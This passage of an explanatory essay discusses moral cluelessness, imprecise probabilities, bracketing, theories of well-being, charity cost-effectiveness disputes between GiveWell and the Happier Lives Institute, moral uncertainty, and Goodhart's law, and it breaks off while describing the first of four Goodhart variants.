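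Lenman also thinks that when the unknown stakes are so enormous, saving one life can give a consequentialist only an extremely weak reason to act. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares his title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, answers that a life is worth the same however much else is at stake. Lenman replies to this sort of defence that an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance is not like one that comes from knowing nothing will happen. The post accepts that people should feel very differently about the two cases, and should badly want more information in the first, but denies that they should choose differently if they can't get any.

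Expected values can guide action when its consequences are never observed, but they don't provide feedback on how it turned out. That feedback would probably have been useless anyway. Mogensen retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, Kühberger learned about the remote effects of his rescue, as most rescuers never do, but this gave him no reason to let another drowning child die.

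### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. She is more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness, which arises when three things are true:

- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B.
- There are also some reasons to think that those of B would tend to be substantially better than those of A.
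- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators can estimate how many children the nets save, but saving children also affects population size, and the evidence conflicts about how. Parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Several of the studies that Mogensen cites find that the fall in births offsets the extra survivors, and the Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now will reduce the population. Other studies find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies range from comparisons between countries to natural experiments, so their findings are hard to combine.

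It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good for everybody else. More people put more strain on water, farmland and wildlife, but they may also produce more inventions, as larger populations seem to have done in the past.

To see how these two questions interact, suppose nets save 100 children, and each life saved counts as one unit of value. The population might rise by 40 or fall by 20, and each additional person might benefit or harm other people by 3 units. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any value the additional lives have in themselves.

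| | Additional people do good | Additional people do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Population rises by 40 | 100 + 120 = 220 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Population falls by 20 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 + 60 = 160 |

The nets do more harm than good in one of the four cases. Giving each case a probability of one quarter would make them look excellent, with an expected value of 100. But the symmetry that justified ignoring the remote effects of helping the old lady is missing here. The argument that the world has too many people doesn't mirror the argument that it has too few, and Greaves points out that two conflicting arguments needn't be equally strong just because neither is conclusive. The nets may also have political effects, since governments may do less for public health when foreigners pay for it, and citizens may stop demanding more.

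*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. There is at least some reason to doubt that the distinction is sharp. Someone who thinks hard enough about the old lady may find systematic reasons in her case too, since people who see the kindness might be kinder themselves that day, or might be late for work.

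### Two acts without a ranking

Some philosophers think a rational person shouldn't settle on one probability when the evidence is consistent with several. They represent that person's opinion by a set of probabilities, each consistent with the evidence. In another invented case, act A is worth 100 if its indirect effects turn out well and nothing if they turn out badly, while act B is worth 50 either way. The evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 that A's indirect effects will turn out well.

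| Probability that A's effects turn out well | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

Neither act is better under every admissible probability, so neither ranks above the other. They aren't equally good either. If they were, any small bonus would make A better, but with 1 added, A is still worse by 9 under the lower probability. Greaves thinks this difference may help explain why people feel uneasy when choosing between charities but not between two identical tins of soup.

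An agent still has to choose between A and B. The maximality rule permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value under every admissible probability, so it permits both. The rule has an awkward result that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone puts the probability of rain somewhere between 30% and 70%. One bet pays her $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees her $5. Yet the rule permits her to refuse each bet in turn, since each has a negative expected value under some admissible probability.

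She could instead rank acts by their lowest admissible expected value, which favours B by 50 to 40. This settles the choice, but it requires her to act as though the lowest estimate were always correct. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better than maximality all things considered, and concludes that nobody is entitled to rule maximality out.

### A mosquito net or a day as Batman's sidekick

Mogensen applies the rule to two real charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children for an average of about $7,500 each. In 2013 it let Miles Scott, who had just finished treatment for leukemia, play a crime fighter beside an actor dressed as Batman while thousands of people watched in the streets of San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the charity saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Peter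 Singer argues that donors who want to do the most good should prefer the nets, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

Mogensen replies that this is true if everything else is equal, but he thinks nearly all of the difference in expected value between donating to the nets and donating to Make-A-Wish comes from possible effects on the distant future, such as a very slight change in the risk of extinction. The evidence about those effects is so poor that the admissible probabilities should be widely spread, and some of them will probably favour Make-A-Wish. If so, an impartial donor who follows the maximality rule isn't required to prefer either donation.

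He admits that he can't prove the probabilities are spread so widely, and rests this step on intuition. The argument depends mostly on that intuition, since a donor who thinks every reasonable probability favors the nets, even slightly, can reject the conclusion. The number of options could also matter. Family planning is a better remedy than Make-A-Wish for someone who fears that nets lead to overpopulation. A stricter rule would permit only acts that rank first under at least one admissible probability, and so might rule out giving to Make-A-Wish.

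Donating directly to protect the distant future doesn't obviously help. Mogensen notes that nobody can observe a project's effects over thousands of years, so donors have to rely on the kind of intuitive guess that has done badly wherever people could check it. He still suspects that the usual recommendations of effective altruists are correct, but he lacks a theory of choice that supports them without understating our ignorance.

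### Guessing anyway

One response is to settle on a single probability anyway. A donor who picks 0.55 in the table above gets an expected value of 55 for A and chooses it. Her neighbour, with the same evidence, may pick 0.45 and choose B, and neither can show that the other is wrong. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) proposes keeping precise probabilities and treating discomfort about the choice as a sign that the probability is fragile and could easily change with more evidence or thought.

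People already make such guesses. Greaves points out that decisions about having children, going to war or giving up caffeine also involve good reasons on each side and no obvious way to weigh them, yet most people manage to decide. This may mean that donors worry too much or that other people worry too little. A best guess gives people something to act on, and feedback can correct part of it. Researchers might learn in a few decades how bed nets affected family size, but no donor will find out how her donation affected the risk of extinction.

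Cowen (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue however uncertain the long run is. Suppose an act's unknown effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. Saving one life then has a 50.04% chance of making the world better overall, while saving 1,000 has an 84% chance. Cowen adds that even a slight idea of some major consequences makes Lenman's argument less plausible.

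Cowen's reply works well against simple cluelessness. It can also work in complex cases, since a bonus of 11 would put A ahead of B under both probabilities in the table. But a larger benefit often brings larger doubts. Nets that save 1,000 children instead of 100 have about ten times the effect on population, so the possible loss of 20 becomes a possible loss of 200. The reply therefore helps most when an act's benefits grow faster than its doubtful side effects, though it offers no new feedback.

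In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) discuss people who would never decide anything if they had to investigate the distant future first. They distinguish between whether a choice is rational and whether the procedure that led to it is. Someone can reasonably use a simple rule that ignores most long-run effects, such as giving to whichever charity has the strongest evidence from trials. Railton gives a similar answer to the question of how long to deliberate.

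Knowing which simple rules to trust is difficult. *Heuristics for clueless agents* presents them as effective, but *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why rules that have worked on a local scale should also work over the very long term. A parent can see within a year that children who wash their hands are ill less often, but this is no evidence about how the habit will affect the world in a thousand years. An agent can act on heuristics and check their near-term results, but it has to take their long-term results on trust.

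### Setting effects aside

An agent could also give the distant future less weight. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as the same benefit today. Mogensen notes that most philosophers reject this kind of discounting, which makes someone's suffering matter less merely because it comes later. Discounting also wouldn't solve the population problem, because an effect 30 years away still counts for 55% as much as one today.

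A sharper limit would exclude all consequences after a certain date. Hajek's *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* lists an appeal to short-term consequences as one of three possible ways to rescue a consequentialism based on actual outcomes. An agent that adopted such a limit could observe a much larger share of the consequences it cared about. But it would have no reason to bury nuclear waste in a container that lasts past that date, even if it knew exactly when the container would leak.

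MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe a different limit, which excludes anything that results from other people's free choices. Under this limit, Hitler's crimes would not be consequences of Richard's mercy. This fits how people usually assign responsibility, but it would be a bad rule for the aid officer, who would have to ignore how the provincial government chose to respond to her pipe repairs.

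The most developed recent proposal, which *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls bracketing, tries to set aside only the effects about which an agent is clueless, whenever they occur. A donor can be confident that bed nets are good for the children who sleep under them. If she has no idea whether the nets are good or bad for people in the distant future, she brackets those people and chooses the nets. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing generally favours projects with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the distant future.

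They offer two versions, which can conflict, as in this invented case. The table lists what three people would gain or lose if an agent chose A over B. The agent knows only that the probability of a wet year is between 20% and 80%.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +10 | −5 |
| Cara | −5 | +10 |
| Total | +4 | +4 |

On "bottom-up" bracketing, the agent considers people one at a time. It can't say whether Ben or Cara would gain in expectation, so it brackets both and chooses B because B is better for Ana. Yet A does more good whether the year is wet or dry. On "top-down" bracketing, the agent looks for the largest groups about which it can reach a verdict. All three people form such a group, so it chooses A. The bottom-up verdict also depends on how the agent sorts the effects. If Ben and Cara live in the same village and the agent goes village by village,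 their village gains 5 in any weather, so it chooses A.

Both versions can also rank acts in a circle. Suppose A is clearly better than B for one town, B is clearly better than C for a second, C is clearly better than A for a third, and every other comparison is hopelessly unclear. Bracketing then favours A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent with these preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the act it started with and less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids this. According to the *Results* of a competition for essays on cluelessness, another essay defends a person-by-person version against their criticisms. On this version, one act is preferred to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. That rule is hard to dispute, but it gives no answer when one person clearly gains and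 another clearly loses.

Bracketing restores guidance but produces these oddities. It also makes feedback more useful, because the remaining effects are mostly measurable. The donor can find out whether children slept under the nets and whether fewer of them died. She should still follow research on the effects she has bracketed, since it may allow her to judge some of them. If births fell by exactly one for each child saved, the population would stay the same size and she could stop worrying about overpopulation. If they fell by less, she would know that the nets had made the population larger, but would still have to decide whether that was good.

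## Deciding what counts as a good outcome

Counting births is not enough to decide whether a larger population is good, and the same is true of much simpler outcomes. The aid officer can count the households with clean water and the drop in illnesses, but to call this a success, she must also judge that less illness is good. Nobody is likely to dispute that. But if the same money could have built a school, she must judge how much health is worth compared with education, and she cannot settle that from her records of wells and illnesses.

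People who disagree about value will draw different conclusions from the same results. Suppose a school makes its pupils less happy but teaches them a great deal. Someone who thinks only happiness matters will want to close it, while someone who values knowledge for its own sake may want to build another.

### Pleasure, preferences and lists

Jeremy Bentham held that the value of an outcome depends only on how intense its pleasures and pains are and how long they last. This view has a solid starting point, since anyone who has had toothache knows that pain is bad, but it has implications that few people accept. One, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, is that we ought to lobotomize people if the simple bodily pleasures they could then enjoy would maximize pleasure overall. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they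 liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are. A hedonist can reply that they may only be afraid of change, and might be just as reluctant to leave if they found out they were already in the tank.

John Stuart Mill's solution was to distinguish higher pleasures, such as intellectual ones, from the lower pleasures that people share with pigs. He held that enough of the higher kind outweighs any quantity of the lower. This rules out the lobotomy, but someone has to decide which pleasures are higher, and Mill left that to people who had experienced both.

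Another answer is that an outcome is better the more it gives people what they want. This respects the choice of the person who refuses the machine, and it lets people decide what their lives should contain. However, people often want things because they are misinformed, or want little because they have learned not to expect more. A girl who has always heard that school is for boys may not want to go, and on this view persuading her sisters to want nothing would be an easy way to help them. Philosophers often respond by counting only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed. But nobody can observe those preferences, so an agent that tries to satisfy them loses much of its feedback on whether it is succeeding.

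Some satisfied preferences also seem not to benefit the person who has them. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. Long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Parfit's wish has come true, but his life does not seem to have gone any better as a result.

Railton, who invented Juan and Linda, prefers a list. He suggests that happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty could all be good in themselves, and that the right act is the one that contributes most to their weighted sum in the long run. If gᵢ is the amount of each good and wᵢ its weight, the value of an outcome is

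V = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

The weights are hard to determine. Suppose a hospital reform makes patients happier by 10 units but reduces their autonomy by 4 units, because doctors now make more of the decisions. If happiness has a weight of 1 and autonomy a weight of 2, the reform is worth 10 − 8 = 2, but raising the weight on autonomy to 3 makes it worth 10 − 12 = −2. Even years of patient surveys might not show which weight is correct.

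G. E. Moore would have objected to adding up the goods at all, because he thought the value of a whole could differ from the summed value of its parts. If a man enjoys watching a dog suffer, the scene contains more pleasure than if he watched with indifference, but most people think his enjoyment makes it worse.

### Whose good, and how to add it up

An agent also has to decide whose good counts. An ethical egoist ranks outcomes by how good they are for himself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a form of consequentialism. Most consequentialists count everyone equally, but they can disagree about who that includes. If an aid project gives families hens to keep in cages, its value may depend on whether the hens' welfare counts.

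Which outcome counts as better can also depend on the period measured. A course of therapy can look better than a year of schooling after six months and worse after thirty years. Even when whole lives are compared, two can contain the same total happiness, with one improving from a miserable childhood and the other declining into a miserable old age. Many people would rather have the life that improves, but an agent that only adds up the happiness in each year must be indifferent between them.

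Adding up benefits and harms across people causes the most trouble. T. M. Scanlon describes a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room while millions of people watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. If small pleasures add up without limit, then with enough viewers it is better to leave him there until the match is over. A consequentialist could deny that small benefits, however many, can outweigh a great harm, but would then have to say how small is too small. Presumably, the suffering of enough people who were each harmed slightly less than Jones could outweigh his. Repeating that comparison with slightly smaller harms each time leads back to the conclusion that the viewers' enjoyment can outweigh his pain.

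When the number of people can change, an agent that maximizes total well-being has to accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living. An agent that maximizes average well-being avoids this, but in a world where everyone is in agony, it would count the birth of someone in slightly less agony as an improvement.

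### Where zero is

Researchers who compare charities have to make many of these choices at once. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that looks for the most cost-effective ways to make people happier, measures good in wellbeing-years. One wellbeing-year is a one-point gain for one person for one year on a scale from 0 to 10, usually of self-reported life satisfaction. For scale, *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025) reports that depression is associated with a loss of 1.3 points in rich countries and unemployment with a loss of about half a point. In 2021, the UK Treasury adopted the method for evaluating policies.

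Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sum of money could either save one person, who would then live for 50 years at level 4, or pay for therapy for 50 people, who would gain 2.5 wellbeing-years each. The therapy is worth 50 × 2.5 = 125. The value of saving the life depends on the neutral point N, the level at which living is neither better nor worse for someone than being dead:

value of the life saved = (4 − N) × 50

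| Neutral point | Saving the life | Therapy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 125 | Saving the life |
| 1.5 | 125 | 125 | Neither |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | Therapy |
| 5 | −50 | 125 | Therapy |

The patients are alive with or without the therapy, so its value is the distance between two points on the scale, which stays the same when the zero point moves. The person whose life is saved lives just as long and reports the same satisfaction in every row.

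*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey results on where people place the neutral point. The results range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread seems to come from how the question was worded. In one British pilot survey, the answer was 1.26 when researchers asked at what level life stops being worth living, and 5.30 when they asked where the balance lies between being satisfied and dissatisfied.

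Both ends of this range cause problems. If the zero point is at 5, saving someone who would have lived at 4 harms them, and a substantial number of people around the world report less than 5. If it is at 0, even a life of constant agony can't be bad, because nobody can report a negative number. Dupret and Plant think any number in between is arguably ad hoc, and that the right one may depend on what well-being is. A hedonist has reason to choose the middle of a happiness scale, where people are neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks well-being consists in people's own judgments of their lives can let each person say where the zero point is.

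### Bed nets or therapy

The Happier Lives Institute and GiveWell have disagreed about this choice with real charities. StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, and the Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets. GiveWell published its own estimates beside the institute's in March 2023, with cash from the charity GiveDirectly for comparison:

| Wellbeing-years per $1,000 | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
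|---|---|---|
| StrongMinds | 77 | 17 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (neutral point 0.5) | 81 | 70 |
| GiveDirectly | 8 | 8 |

GiveWell concluded that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as the nets, though it thought anything from 5% to 80% was possible.

The Happier Lives Institute and GiveWell disagreed about StrongMinds mostly on matters of fact. The institute had estimated that each member of a patient's household gets 53% of the benefit she does, and lowered this to 38% after a critic found a mistake in its data. GiveWell guessed 15%. It also made deductions because patients may tell interviewers what they want to hear, large programmes tend to work less well than trials, and the benefits of a few weeks of therapy may fade sooner than the institute assumed. The institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) objected that GiveWell had cut the estimated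 effect per patient by 83%, from 10.5 wellbeing-years to 1.8, when the evidence clearly supported only a twentieth of this cut. The institute found almost half of the rest plausible but was unsure of the size.

More data then brought the two sides closer. *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) puts the institute's estimate at 1.80 wellbeing-years per patient, the figure GiveWell had reached by guesswork. The institute's estimate per $1,000 is still higher than GiveWell's, at 40 wellbeing-years, because StrongMinds now spends about $45 on each patient and GiveWell had assumed $105. But the only randomized trial of a StrongMinds programme found very small effects, and relying on it alone would have reduced the estimate to about 7, slightly worse than cash. McGuire and colleagues gave the trial a weight of 20% because it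 tested an early pilot with teenagers, 44% of whom never attended a session. A trial closer to what StrongMinds does today could show whether they were right to give the earlier one so little weight.

The value of the nets depends partly on the neutral point, the level of satisfaction above which living counts as a benefit. A trial would not settle where that point lies. The institute assumed that averting a death costs $3,000 and gives someone 50 more years at an average satisfaction of 4.95. With a neutral point of 0.5, the benefit is (4.95 − 0.5) × 50 ÷ 3, or about 74 wellbeing-years per $1,000. Smaller benefits from avoided grief and higher incomes bring the total to 81. Moving the neutral point to 2 lowers the total to 56. At 5, saving the life counts as a slight harm, and the only benefits left are the grief and income effects.

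On these figures for nets, StrongMinds comes out ahead if the neutral point is above about 0.7 using the original estimate of 77, or above 4.3 using GiveWell's 17. Using the institute's current estimate of 40, the two charities are level at 2.9, almost exactly the average answer in the surveys that Dupret and Plant collected. This match is partly a coincidence, because the costs of both charities have changed, but it shows that the institute's better evidence about therapy has done little to settle the choice.

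The choice also depends on why death is bad. GiveWell used deprivationism, the view that death is bad because people lose good years of life. On some other views, a baby loses less by dying than an adult does because it has little connection with its future. Epicurus held that death is not bad at all for the person who dies. The Happier Lives Institute said that GiveWell had chosen some of the assumptions most favourable to saving lives. Depending on such assumptions, its own earlier estimates ranged from the nets being 1.3 times as good as StrongMinds to StrongMinds being 12 times as good as the nets.

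The Happier Lives Institute now says it takes no position on these questions, though it once concluded that StrongMinds was better "under almost all assumptions". In 2023 it added the Against Malaria Foundation as a second top charity. The institute's *How we vet charities* lists its current top charities as StrongMinds and Friendship Bench, which offers therapy in Zimbabwe, and the foundation's nets do not appear in the institute's comparison chart. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, declined for now to adopt the institute's recommendations and called the decision unusually difficult.

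GiveWell still ranks StrongMinds below its top charities, but thinks subjective well-being deserves more study. Its usual method is to set "moral weights", numbers for how much different outcomes are worth. The current ones, which GiveWell (2025) sets out, start from a value of 1 for doubling one person's consumption for a year:

| Outcome | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Treating one child's clubfoot | 30 |
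| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a 40-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

By these weights, treating five children for clubfoot (150) is somewhat better than saving a five-year-old's life (134). In early 2019, when GiveWell based the weights mainly on its staff's opinions, averting a child's death was worth 48 and an adult's 85. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults', and it raised both figures to 100. Later it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on how the value should vary with age. GiveWell calls the result unsatisfactory and too ad hoc. Its reviews of past grants can correct its estimate of how many children a programme saved, but not the value it assigns to saving a child's life.

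### Goods that resist a single scale

Some philosophers doubt that any number could be right. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would still not clearly beat Michelangelo. Chang thinks composers and artists can still be compared. Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a terrible sculptor. If Talentlessi improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd for one tiny step to make him impossible to compare with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

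A consequentialist who gives every outcome a number cannot represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. He may not need numbers, since he can reject any option that is worse than another and choose freely among the rest. But a series of free choices can lead to a worse outcome. A city could give up a good concert hall for a museum that is on a par with it, then years later give up the museum for a concert hall that is slightly worse than the first but also on a par with the museum. Neither exchange was a mistake by itself, but the city now has a worse concert hall than it started with. To avoid this, it would have to take its earlier choices into account when making new ones.

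People's refusal to trade lives for money is ambiguous evidence for Chang's side. GiveWell commissioned new surveys in 2025, and IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that roughly a quarter of the Kenyan respondents would not choose cash over saving one more child's life, however many people received the cash. Anyone who prefers the life every time is ranking the two firmly. Other respondents may have rejected the question, and IDinsight could not tell the two groups apart.

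### Any morality as consequentialism

An agent that promises to judge acts by their outcomes may not have committed itself to much, even if it can rank every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks an act is wrong if it violates the Ten Commandments. He could become a consequentialist and keep all the same verdicts by ranking outcomes in which he violates a commandment below those in which he doesn't. Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory. It works because they usually count everything that would be true if an act were performed, including the act itself, as part of the act's outcome.

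Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. If broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. To avoid this conclusion, a consequentializer can let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. Because Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs, although a bystander has no reason to prefer it.

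In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that consequentializing undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. People find consequentialism compelling because it seems obvious that producing the best outcome can't be wrong. Muñoz thinks this seems obvious only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley leaves one person dead instead of five, so a consequentializer who wants to call the push wrong must say that killing is bad in itself, apart from its effects. But then there is more to an act than what it produces, and it is no longer obvious that only outcomes could make it wrong.

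A consequentializer can answer that acts produce themselves, as when someone goes running for its own sake. Muñoz suggests that some acts are instead responses to what has already happened, such as a promise. He also summarizes a related argument by Paul Hurley, who finds two claims in the compelling idea. One is that it is always permissible to do the best act, which is hard to deny but which a deontologist can accept. The other is distinctively consequentialist but much easier to deny, because it says that it is always permissible to do the act with the best outcome.

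An agent that hopes to learn from results gets no feedback on whether an act is bad in itself. If a man counts breaking his promise as a bad outcome, he knows the result as soon as he breaks it, and nothing that happens later can show that he was wrong to count it. He could learn something if he also predicted that breaking it would damage his friendship, because the friendship might survive. An aspiring consequentialist can value acts as well as their effects, but its commitment to evidence means something only if it names later events that could count against its choice.

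### Trusting some intuitions and not others

Consequentialists often ask people to distrust their moral intuitions, such as the feeling that a drowning child nearby matters more than a dying child abroad. But they also rely on intuitions when they choose which outcomes count as good. As a test, Plant and colleagues ask whether you would be disappointed if a charity you gave to neither made anyone happier nor reduced any suffering. They think a yes suggests that happiness is what ultimately matters. That answer does suggest that happiness matters, but it doesn't show that nothing else does, because a donor might also be disappointed to learn that a charity had made people happier by lying to them.

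GiveWell used intuitions to check the institute's results. The institute's original figures implied that giving therapy to about 20 people was as good as saving a child's life. GiveWell found this unintuitive and became more doubtful of the estimates behind it. A consequentialist might object that the estimates were meant to correct such intuitions.

He can still distrust some intuitions more than others if he has a reason. People have an obvious interest in believing that distant strangers matter less, because the belief saves them money. The belief that agony is bad for whoever is in agony brings no such advantage, and people hold it about strangers and enemies too. This is a fair reason to keep it, but it doesn't help with finer questions, such as whether a life at level 2 is worth living. Five of the eight results that Dupret and Plant collected came only from people in Britain, or probably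 in Britain. Most of these people had presumably never lived for long at level 2, so they had to imagine it.

### Pursuing the wrong target

People who energetically pursue a mistaken goal may do more harm than people with no goal at all. *Deontologist Envy* (ozymandias, 2017) considers ordinary Stalinists, who supported an ideology that killed millions while sincerely believing they were on the side of good. Short of giving up Stalinism, the best thing they could have done was stay on the sofa watching television. Feeling sure of being right does not protect people from doing evil, since nearly everyone who does evil feels sure of it.

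The blogger ozymandias takes this seriously but denies that it can be a whole morality. Persuading people, going to rallies and giving to charity all do harm when a Stalinist does them, but someone who avoided all such actions would never help anyone. The blogger instead proposes a short list of things not to do even for an excellent reason, such as attacking peaceful people, and two firm rules about evidence, which are never to deceive yourself deliberately and never to hide inconvenient facts.

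The rules about evidence work better against mistakes about how to reach a goal than against bad goals. The blogger thinks most rank-and-file Stalinists had a good goal and were horribly wrong about how to reach it. If so, honest reports of the famine in Ukraine should have changed their minds, because they wanted people to be fed. Someone who wanted to destroy the peasantry as a class would have read the same reports as signs of progress. Prohibitions on violence offer some protection against such a person, or against becoming one, because they don't depend on having the right goal.

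### Spreading one's bets

An agent that doubts its own target can also give some weight to others. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose treating uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts. The agent assigns each moral theory a credence, meaning its probability of being true, and chooses the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(*a*) = c₁v₁(*a*) + c₂v₂(*a*) + … + cₙvₙ(*a*)

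where cᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and vᵢ(*a*) is how choiceworthy the act is if that theory is true.

This works well for the neutral point. If a donor thinks the neutral point is equally likely to be 0 or 2, saving the life in the invented example has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, compared with 125 for therapy. She should switch to therapy only if she thinks the neutral point has more than a 75% chance of being 2.

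The calculation is possible because both values are in wellbeing-years. Different theories usually have no common unit. Suppose a donor gives 60% credence to a theory on which act A is worth 10 and B nothing, and 40% to a theory on which B is worth 10 and A nothing. Then A has an expected value of 6 and B has 4. But we could double every number in the second theory without changing how it compares acts, and B would then have the higher expected value, 8 to 6. Neither theory specifies how to convert its units into the other's.

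One proposal is to rescale the theories so that their values are equally spread out across the available acts. Here the gap between A and B would then be the same size in both theories, and A would win because the more probable theory favors it. Without some limit like this, a theory that hardly anyone believes could decide everything if its stakes were large enough. But an equal spread is controversial, because a theory on which almost nothing matters much would get the same influence as one on which a great deal is at stake. Some theories also only rank acts, so they have no distances to rescale.

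An aspiring consequentialist's credences about what is good may also never improve. A hedonist and someone who accepts Railton's list of goods can make exactly the same forecast of a new school's effects. If they do, then by Bayes' rule, observing those effects doesn't change the odds between their theories.

### Living with the results

John Dewey thought people could still learn about ends from experience. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he recalls Charles Lamb's story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners touch the hot meat and lick their fingers, and soon people are burning down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thinks the story is absurd because the villagers value the pork without considering what they lose to get it. In his view, sensible people hold an end provisionally, as an "end-in-view" that guides what they do next. When they learn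 what reaching it requires and what else it brings about, they may change the end as well as the means.

Suppose the aid officer brings a tap to every house in a village. A year later, the women tell her that they are healthier but lonely, because they used to talk at the well. She had never thought of company as something a water project should protect. In the next village she puts in a shared washing place, and from then on she asks about company as well as illness, because meeting her original target showed her that it left something out.

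But her test may be circular. She probably recognized the loneliness as bad because she already thought company was good. If so, the women's reports reminded her of that value but didn't test it. It would be worse if the result had changed her values and she then used the new ones to approve of that result, like a man who is content with having taken a drug because the drug makes him content with everything.

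Dewey's defenders can reply that checking beliefs about facts is circular in a similar way. The officer trusts her water meter because it agrees with other instruments, and trusts those partly because they agree with one another, but she can still discover that one of them is broken. Similarly, she can test her concern for health against her concern for company, as long as she doesn't doubt everything at once. People can also ask whether they would still approve of a result if they knew how they came to approve of it. The man with the drug might answer no once the dose had worn off.

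This makes the circularity less of a problem, but some errors can persist. Slaveholders lived with the results of slavery for generations, and many were satisfied with them. They would have learned something different if they had given equal weight to the experience of the people they enslaved. But to see why they should, they had to accept that those people's good counted as much as their own. A slaveholder who denied this could interpret every result in his own favour.

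Dewey's method also needs someone who lives with the result and can compare it with the alternative. A woman who has been through therapy can compare her life before and after, and the officer can ask the villagers what they miss. But nobody can compare living at level 2 with being dead.

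## How a measure comes apart from the goal

Suppose the aid officer no longer doubts her goal, which is fewer illnesses from dirty water. She can't count the illnesses that never happened, so she counts taps, and her superiors promote the officers who install the most. Soon officers install taps in villages that already had clean wells, because those villages are near the main pipe and the work is cheap. Everyone still has the same goal, but the number of taps stopped being a reasonable guide to health when officers began choosing villages to increase it.

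In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) connects Goodhart's law with the British government's failed attempt in the 1980s to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. People now usually quote a later version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A target here is a figure that people try to reach, and the goal is what they hoped the figure would represent.

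At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim. He thought that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Exam scores were one of his examples. Under ordinary teaching, they are a useful sign of what pupils know. Once teachers teach for the scores, they become a less reliable sign. The teaching also gets worse, which Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover.

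### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its connection with the goal. In the simplest, called regressional, anyone who selects by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. For example, a basketball team picked by height alone will probably be better than one picked at random, but not as good as its height suggests, because some of the tall players can't catch (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

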